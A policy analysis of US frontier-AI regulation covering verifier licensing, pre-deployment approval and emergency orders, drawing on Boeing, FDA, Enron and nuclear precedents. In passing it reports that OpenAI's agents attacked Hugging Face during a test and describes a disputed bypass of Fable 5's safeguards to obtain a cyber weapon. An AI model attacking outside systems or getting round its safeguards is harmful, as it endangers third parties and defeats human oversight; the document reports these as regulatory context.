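Supporters reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. In *What They're Saying*, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Andrew Freedman, who heads the pro-verification group Fathom, argues against writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place" and favours competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. This is a good reason to keep test methods out of the statute, but a weaker one for leaving the acceptable level of danger undefined, since Congress could set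 a maximum probability of catastrophe and let verifiers choose how to estimate it.

**Liability.** The bill also limits verifiers' liability. Victims could sue a licensed organisation only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might accept the work without some protection, but under this bill a verifier that carelessly overlooked a fatal danger could lose its licence and its business, yet victims could not sue it.

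The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance instead, so that insurers stake their own money on their judgment of the risk. Insurers have a strong reason to find dangers that could cost them money. But their losses are capped at the policy limit, so they have little financial reason to distinguish a disaster just above that limit from one a hundred times worse.

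Bullock complained that an earlier draft, published in June, might not require a developer to do anything meaningful about an auditor's recommendations. Bullock called the July bill the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, but it only partly fixes this problem. A very large developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for denying access or misleading officials. The verification section sets no express penalty for rejecting the recommended repairs, although the Under Secretary could write rules that make some of them compulsory.

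The July text creates the Under Secretary's post in one sentence of its definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for frameworks, for verification organisations and for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. None of the nine sections in the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets up or funds the Under Secretary's office, and the fees that office could charge would cover only the cost of registering developers. The June draft gave similar work to the existing federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and authorised $100 million a year for it.

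The Foundation for American Innovation replies that Commerce would only set licensing criteria and step in when a catastrophe is imminent. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Trahan's office also quotes, sees outside evaluation as a fast way to build capacity. A limited role for Commerce and the use of outside evaluators would both reduce the number of officials needed, but someone in government would still have to recognise a poor assessment.

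The market may also develop slowly. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. If writing the licensing rules took the full 180 days, the requirement would start no earlier than about 18 months after enactment. ARI and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, both object to overriding state laws before the federal replacements are ready.

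### Having the government assign the evaluator

The July bill leaves each very large developer to hire its own verification organisation. Having the government assign evaluators would address the conflict of interest more directly than a ban on shared financial interests does.

The best evidence for assigning auditors to companies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment with 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) had auditors assigned at random to about half of them. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a fixed fee, and in the second year it paid more to those who were accurate. Other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than auditors hired by the plants to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The plants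 they audited also cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. A second inspector can also repeat a pollution reading more easily than a judgment about a safety framework. America has only a handful of very large AI developers, and a verifier with three clients has a strong reason not to anger any of them, even if an official assigned the verifier, unless the official also controls the fee and the renewal.

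### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, lets approved manufacturers do much of the work of certifying their own aircraft. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work on the agency's behalf, and about 45 FAA staff supervised them.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the horizontal tail each time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The safety analysis Boeing had given the FAA still used the 0.6-degree figure.

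Boeing also failed to tell the FAA group that decided on pilot training about the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The group's report therefore left MCAS out, as did the pilots' manuals. When Boeing later settled a criminal charge, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had also withheld the result of a 2012 simulator session, in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome catastrophic.

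In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed 189 people. The same sequence caused an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people in March 2019, and regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX.

Delegation was only part of the cause, since Boeing also misled officials who dealt with the company directly. But delegation left the FAA with few people who understood the system well enough to notice what was missing. It also exposed Boeing's own checkers to pressure. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

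Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes to systems like MCAS. The FAA approves each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf and assigns advisers to these employees, and the law penalises managers who interfere with the employees' work. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical new design feature, it must also examine the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

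In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

The duty to disclose is the part most worth copying for AI. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to give its verifier what the verifier requests, but Boeing's most important omission was a change that outsiders did not know to ask about. An AI developer that gives a model new tools or removes a safeguard should have to tell the verifier without being asked.

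### PIP's breast implants

In the EU, private companies called notified bodies certify many medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay the notified body that certifies their products. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) from 1997. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared.

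TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the silicone and the purchase records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women in 65 countries had the implants. A British government review in 2012 found that PIP's implants were roughly twice as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence of a long-term threat to health.

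Victims sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, as well as the manufacturer. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A dishonest manufacturer could exploit this, because those checks were the surest way to get such evidence. French courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

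The EU's 2017 medical device regulation now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of samples. National authorities and the European Commission jointly assess the notified bodies before they can work under the new rules. These tougher standards reduced the number of certifiers, and manufacturers faced long queues. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. A strict licensing system for AI verifiers could cause the same shortage.

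The EU AI Act relies on notified bodies too, mainly for AI in products such as medical devices and for some biometric systems. Providers of most other high-risk systems, including systems that screen job applicants, will certify their own compliance.

### Enron's auditor and the board that inspects auditors

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships outside its published accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work, so a dispute over the accounts would have put the other work at risk as well as the audit. When one of the firm's own accounting experts objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed the expert from its Enron work. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as Enron came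 under investigation.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors now choose them and set the fee. Auditors can no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the lead partner must change every five years.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which public companies and brokers fund through a compulsory fee. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and others at least every three years, and it can fine or ban them. It publishes the faults it finds in individual audits. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality control private if the firm fixes the problems within a year, which gives the firm a reason to fix them.

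In its 2024 inspections, the board still found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. In these audits, the auditor had signed its opinion without enough evidence. The rate at the four largest firms fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so these rates overstate the problem across all companies, and a deficient audit does not prove that the accounts were wrong. But company auditing has written standards and more than twenty years of public inspection. The first auditors of frontier AI will have neither, so legislators should expect much of their early work to be inadequate.

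Audit firms can also cheat on inspections. In 2019 KPMG, one of the four largest firms, paid a $50 million penalty after staff used stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork beforehand. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

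### A checklist for judging an audit scheme

- **Who selects the auditor?** A regulator or a random draw is safest. If the company chooses, it should have to explain publicly why it dismissed an auditor, since a dismissal soon after a critical report is a warning sign.
- **Who pays?** The industry can bear the cost, but through a levy or a fixed fee that the company cannot cut. The auditor should have no other business with the company.
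- **What access does the auditor get?** It should be able to interview staff privately, arrive unannounced, keep notes and test the version of the model that people actually use. The company should have to volunteer important changes.
- **Who reads the full report?** The regulator should receive it directly from the auditor, before the company can redact anything. The public version should say what kinds of information are missing and why.
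- **What happens after a bad finding?** The company should have a deadline to repair the fault or justify its refusal to the regulator, which should be able to order the repair. If the only duty is to send a reply, a company can comply without making anything safer.
- **Who audits the auditor?** A public body should repeat a sample of assessments, publish the error rate for each firm and withdraw licences. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order repeat assessments of very large developers, but it creates no licence for the auditors of merely large ones. Illinois does not license its auditors either.

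## Requiring permission before deployment

An unfavorable audit blocks a release only if the law requires a favorable one first. Pre-deployment approval bars a company from releasing a product until a public authority permits it, which puts the burden of proof on the company. The company must show that the product is acceptable, and the product stays off the market while the evidence is uncertain. Without such a rule, a regulator must show that a product is dangerous or illegal before stopping it, and the product stays on sale in the meantime. Nobody can yet measure some of the main dangers of AI, so uncertain cases will be common and the burden of proof could decide many of them.

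### Four forms of control before release

| Form | What the company must do | If the authority does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Tell the authority about the product | The company goes ahead | EU developers have two weeks to report a model that meets the systemic-risk threshold |
| Waiting period | File its plans and wait a fixed time, during which the authority may object | The company goes ahead when the time ends | First human trials of a drug in the US |
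| Product approval | Prove that the product meets a standard | The product stays off the market | New medicines |
| Company licence | Prove that it is competent to carry out the activity | The company cannot operate | Airlines, banks |

If an authority has too few staff, dangerous products get through under a waiting period, and good ones are held back under product approval. Licensing companies requires fewer decisions, because a licensed company can usually change its products without asking again. But the authority has to trust the company's judgement about each product, and it may hesitate to revoke a licence because that is such a drastic step.

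### How American drug approval works

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began reviewing new drugs before sale under a 1938 law, which required companies to file evidence that a drug was safe and let them sell it after 60 days unless the agency objected.

In September 1960 the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had doubts but no proof of serious harm. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. In November 1961 European doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Few were American, although the company had already sent pills to more than 1,000 American doctors for "trials" that needed no permission.

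Congress responded in 1962 by requiring proof that a drug works as well as proof that it is safe, and by barring sales until the FDA says yes. It also strengthened the agency's control over trials. The modern process has five steps:

1. **Application to test.** The company submits its laboratory and animal results with a trial plan, then waits 30 days. It may begin if the FDA does not object.
2. **Clinical hold.** The FDA can block or halt a trial if the risk to participants is unreasonable or the company has supplied too little information to judge it. Lapteva and Pariser (2016) found that the agency put about 9% of new applications on hold in the year they studied.
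3. **Staged trials.** The company usually tests the drug on 20 to 100 people, then on up to several hundred, then on 300 to 3,000.
4. **Approval.** The FDA aims to decide on a standard application within ten months of accepting it for review, or six months for a priority drug. If it misses the target, the drug stays off the market.
5. **Studies after approval.** Since 2007 the FDA has been able to order further safety studies of drugs already on sale.

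If the FDA does not respond, a company may therefore start a trial on 50 consenting volunteers, but it may not sell the drug to millions of people. An AI law could likewise require a short wait before a limited release and explicit approval before a general one. The comparison does not hold for models that can act on their own. A drug trial endangers mainly its participants, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

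### Harm from bad approvals and harm from delay

The painkiller Vioxx shows how much harm a bad approval can do. The FDA approved it in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Companies withdrew only three over safety, but 32% of the products had a safety event after approval, usually a new warning.

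Delay also harms patients, who go without drugs that would have helped them. Economists and doctors began to study this "drug lag" in the 1970s. Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and concluded that the law cost patients more than it saved them. But introductions also fell in Britain, which did not then require proof that a drug worked. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) estimated that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. This suggests the law caused a substantial part of the American decline, but not all of it.

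Practolol, a heart drug available in Britain but not in America, is one of the best-known examples of the drug lag, and it supports both sides of the debate. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors then discovered that it could damage patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

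Much of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more staff, and reviews became much faster. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that about 64% of the new drugs approved in both America and Europe between 2001 and 2010 reached America first. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, against at most 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. Their estimate supports funding a regulator properly more than it supports abolishing approval, because the FDA was still checking every drug.

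The FDA can also approve a drug early, based on indirect evidence such as a shrinking tumour, but the company must later confirm that patients benefit. Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received this accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. More than five years later, companies had withdrawn 22%, and only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials.

Withdrawing approval can also be slow. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A large trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022 Congress let the FDA require companies to start their confirmatory trials before approval. An AI regulator that grants provisional permission should set an expiry date, so that the company loses permission if it doesn't produce the missing evidence.

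Drug regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a bad drug can be identified and have lawyers, while people who die waiting for a good drug usually never learn that it would have helped. This imbalance may be weaker in AI, since a few rich companies can complain loudly about every week of delay. The drug studies also cover many separate, limited errors, so they are of little help in deciding how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a single catastrophe.

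### Whether licensing stopped nuclear power

Critics of requiring approval often cite American nuclear power. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then placed no orders for decades. Under the older rules, a company needed one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it. Regulators could demand changes during construction, when changes cost the most, and opponents could challenge the plant after it was built.

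The timing only partly fits the critics' account. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth in electricity demand slowed sharply and interest rates rose, so utilities had less need for large plants and paid more to finance them. Reactor orders had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 led to tougher rules. South Korea also licenses its reactors, and Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that construction costs there fell over time.

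Researchers attribute some of the rise in nuclear construction costs to regulation. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to keep radiation in, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

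More recent projects show the same mixture. NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor design for review by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a heavy burden for a new company. The commission approved the design, but NuScale and its customers cancelled the first plant in 2023 after its projected electricity price rose by about half. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia received its licences in 2012 and took until 2024 to finish two reactors, at more than twice the expected cost.

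Licensing therefore made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it probably did not stop the industry by itself. The stronger criticism is that the commission's mandate was to judge a reactor's dangers without weighing them against the pollution from the coal plant a utility might build instead. In 2024 Congress told the commission to regulate without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power, and a 2025 executive order set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors.

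In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and argues that differences between the technologies can be instructive too. One difference is lifespan. A reactor may run for 60 years, so a year's delay takes up a small share of its useful life, whereas a rival may overtake an AI model within months.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

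On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order gives officials no power to refuse a release, and this part of it may not be read as authority for compulsory licensing.

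The period was a compromise. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14.

As written, the review is close to notification, but within weeks the administration was controlling releases more tightly. It revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Then, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this restriction to pressure from the administration. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress, on the political left, reaches the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De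 Facto Licensing System*.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A developer cannot prepare to meet a standard it hasn't seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

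The legal basis is also weak. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that a compulsory permit system would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one that lacked it. But a company that depends on the government's goodwill may comply without challenging the system in court.

### The Senate draft and the companies' plans

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed giving the government an explicit power to block the release of models it deemed unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) also describes a "duty of care" that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Part of the measure would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

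Who would bear the burden of proof would depend on details that the negotiators had not settled. With a power to block models "deemed unsafe", the government would have to justify blocking a model. But the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The plan would be close to product approval if developers had to provide that proof before release, but closer to an investigation if the secretary could only ask for it afterwards.

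The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Maria Cantwell wanted the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

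The two leading American developers have proposed giving the government quite different powers. OpenAI's June plan would require models to be evaluated by a federal centre before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the centre could not block a model, and that the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. It published this plan alongside *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by its chief executive, Amodei.

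In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the idea to models that companies use internally. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, lists its five proposals:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine frontier models, with power to block both releases and internal training.
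- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- An agency would stop the training or deployment of models whose abilities had outgrown their safeguards.

The wait is meant to slow a cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems. It would delay one internal use of a model, which customers might already have by then. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. That exemption is sensible, but its limits are hard to enforce because a better method of training a model to follow instructions can also make it more useful.

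Parekh describes the testing power and the capability thresholds together as "something close to a license to train". The two measures would put the burden of proof on the developer before the model is finished, much earlier than the Senate draft would.

### Objections from three directions

Opponents of licensing often argue that it protects the companies already in the market. AEI, a Washington think tank, warns of a "competitive moat" that shuts out new firms. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford months of testing more easily than a start-up can. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. The expense for start-ups would depend on the threshold for licensing and on who pays for the tests. Free government tests could remove much of the disadvantage, but start-ups would still face the delay.

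The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objects that the executive branch could extract concessions from a company that needs government approval to earn revenue. An administration could, for example, demand changes to what a chatbot tells users about politics. This danger is serious under the present arrangement, in which the criteria are unpublished and requests are informal. It would be smaller under a statute that required written reasons, limited the permissible grounds to named safety risks and gave companies a quick appeal.

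The Trump administration rejects compulsory licensing in principle. It criticised "overly burdensome regulation" in the June order, and in September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Trump also suggested the regulation some AI leaders wanted would bankrupt their industry. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). But the administration had itself restricted two leading models by the end of June, so in practice it objects more to binding procedures than to government control.

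Supporters of stricter rules think voluntary review leaves too much discretion to companies. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than 15 other groups asked Senate leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. They also wanted compulsory independent evaluation before companies use models internally or release them. A company's promise to cooperate with testers does little if the company can stop a test when the results look bad.

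American developers might also challenge a permit system as a restriction on speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) classifies limits on releasing models openly as an "administrative prior restraint", in which officials forbid speech before it is published. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, go to court themselves and prove their case there. Applying that rule to AI models would move the burden of proof back to the government. It is unsettled whether courts would do so, particularly for a model that can carry out attacks as well as produce text.

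### A waiting period for a model updated every six weeks

Suppose Alder, the fictional chatbot company, releases a new version of its model every six weeks, or about nine a year. One is a new base model trained from scratch, and the other eight are the same model with further training. Each version scores 4% higher than the last on a test of hacking ability. A law requires Alder to wait 30 days before releasing a "new" model.

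| What counts as new | Reviews per year | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the model's weights | 9 | Every version arrives 30 days late |
| A new base model | 1 | Eight versions reach the public unreviewed |
| A score 10% above the previous version's | 0 | Nothing qualifies, although the score rises by about 42% over the year |
| A score 10% above the last reviewed version's | 3 | Every third version waits |

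If every change needs permission, the authority would have a file on Alder open for 30 of every 42 days. Five such companies would send it about 45 files a year, with nearly four open at any time. Most would concern small changes, which would encourage reviewers to approve everything. If only a new base model needs permission, the workload would be light, but Alder could add a dangerous ability through further training and nobody would check it.

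Measuring from the last reviewed version is the best of the four, because Alder cannot escape review by improving in small steps. This method still depends on a test that measures the right ability. The law should also cover new tools, since giving a model control of a web browser can make it more dangerous without changing its weights.

A longer wait causes a different problem, because a developer may replace a model before the wait ends. California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, would bar the largest developers from using a frontier model to automate AI research until a set time after its weights last changed. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) notes that the bill does not yet specify how long. If the wait were 60 days, Alder could never use its newest version for this research, because it would replace that version after 42 days. It would have to keep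 an older version unchanged and use that instead. With a 14-day wait, it could use its newest version for 28 days out of every 42.

The FDA faces the same problem when companies change how they make an approved drug. A major change needs approval, a moderate one usually needs 30 days' notice, and the company can describe a minor one in its annual report. For medical devices that use AI, the agency can also approve a plan for future changes, and updates that stay within the plan need no new permission. An AI regulator could copy both methods.

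### What an approver needs in order to say no

An approver needs a standard for how much risk is too much. The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. Khan finds that OpenAI's plan relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. A narrower standard would be easier to apply. For example, a model that can break into a well-defended test network without help might need safeguards that a team of experts cannot defeat in 200 hours.

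The approver also needs a test whose result could lead it to refuse permission. Khan notes that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to improve itself, and OpenAI's plan leaves a federal centre to develop the methods later. The classified test in the June order covers only hacking. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass, but it also makes a refusal harder to challenge. Even a good test is better at finding a dangerous ability than at proving that a model lacks one, so the law has to specify how much testing without finding one is enough for approval.

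Without a deadline, officials can refuse a model by never deciding, but a deadline may make them rush. Downing and colleagues (2017) found that drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The law must also say what happens if the authority misses the deadline. OpenAI's plan would let the developer go ahead, which rewards a company for answering questions slowly. Refusing permission by default would punish a company for the government's lack of staff. A fairer rule would pause the deadline while the authority waits for information from the company, and allow the authority one extension if it gives written reasons.

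Requiring permission before deployment takes people who can test the models. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers in the United States and suggests that government evaluators might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. If Congress sets a deadline for those evaluators before giving them staff, a rule that approves models by default when the deadline passes will let almost every model through.

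## Stopping a system or a whole activity: emergency orders, recalls and moratoria

Approval before release catches only the dangers that testers find in time, and a model can cause harm inside a company before anyone decides to release it. A government therefore needs powers to stop systems that are already running. It can suspend one company's product, recall copies already in use, or impose a moratorium, which halts a whole class of activity by anyone. These measures burden different people, so they need different evidence to justify them and different procedures for ending them.

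| | Suspension | Recall | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence it should require | Specific signs of a serious and near danger, even if the cause is unknown | A confirmed fault or breach of the law in a product people are using | A danger common to the whole activity that separate orders could not control |
| How long it should last | Weeks, renewable only on fresh evidence | Until the company has repaired or removed the product | A fixed number of months |
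| Who should review it | A hearing officer within weeks, then a court | The regulator, by counting the copies still in use; a court if the company objects | The legislature, and a court that can test the reasons |
| What should end it | A repair, or evidence that the danger is absent | Verified repair or removal | Expiry, or safety rules that replace the halt |

Officials must be able to suspend a product on incomplete evidence, because the harm may happen while they wait for certainty. A suspension made on that basis should expire quickly. A moratorium also stops companies that have done nothing wrong, so officials should have to show why orders against individual companies would not be enough.

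### Why nobody can recall released weights

A recall works if the maker can reach the product. In November 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 950 driverless cars by updating their software. A developer can just as easily withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

Downloaded weights are ordinary computer files that anyone who has them can copy and run offline on a private machine. The developer has no reliable list of who holds a copy, and deleting the original from a hosting site only prevents new downloads from that site. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them publicly, and Meta could not get the copies back. Releasing a safer version doesn't solve the problem either, because people who want the dangerous version can keep it and train away its safeguards.

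Emergency orders also cannot fully control an open model after its release. Under the FRONTIER Act text on Representative Trahan's website, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer could not escape the order by renaming or copying the model. But it would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. Officials could press hosting sites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. That would deter casual users more than determined attackers, so officials can reliably stop an open model only before its release.

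### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American government has already forced two frontier models offline. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

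The department probably relied on export-control law. As Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), officials can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires it to get an export licence, without public rulemaking. They had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The law fits this use badly because a foreigner who types a question into a chatbot receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, neither the statute nor the regulations establish that such access is an export.

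The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Trump's adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that the technique had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. According to S&P Global, the official in charge of export controls later said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. But as Just Security noted, the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

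The suspension ended in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the remaining controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future frontier models before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The government never published conditions for lifting the order, so outsiders cannot tell which promises it required.

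The government acted quickly, as an emergency power should allow. But it published no standard for the order, set no expiry date and held no hearing. Without those safeguards, such a power would be easy to use against a company that had only annoyed the administration. Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic called for a transparent statutory process, and Rozenshtein argues that Congress should create one.

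### How an emergency order would work under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. An order could be narrow, for example covering one group of users or applying only while a particular safeguard is missing.

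1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the danger exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order, and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
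3. **Final order.** While the provisional order is still in effect, the Secretary may replace it with a final order lasting up to 90 days. This requires a written finding with facts and reasons.
4. **Renewal.** The Secretary may renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only on a new finding based on current facts. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.
5. **Court.** The developer may challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court decides otherwise.

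Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must lift the order when the developer meets those conditions or the danger has passed. If a developer asks for the order to be lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Suppose the Secretary serves an order on Alder, the fictional chatbot company, on 1 March, and both sides use all the time they have:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
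| 1 March | Provisional order takes effect |
| 4 March | Last day to send Congress a copy |
| 11 March | Last day for Alder to request a hearing |
| 10 April | Last day for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 14 April | Secretary issues a final order, a day before the provisional one would lapse |
| 15 April | Alder sues |
| 25 April | Last day for the court to set a schedule |
| 13 July | Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
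| 11 October | First renewal lapses |

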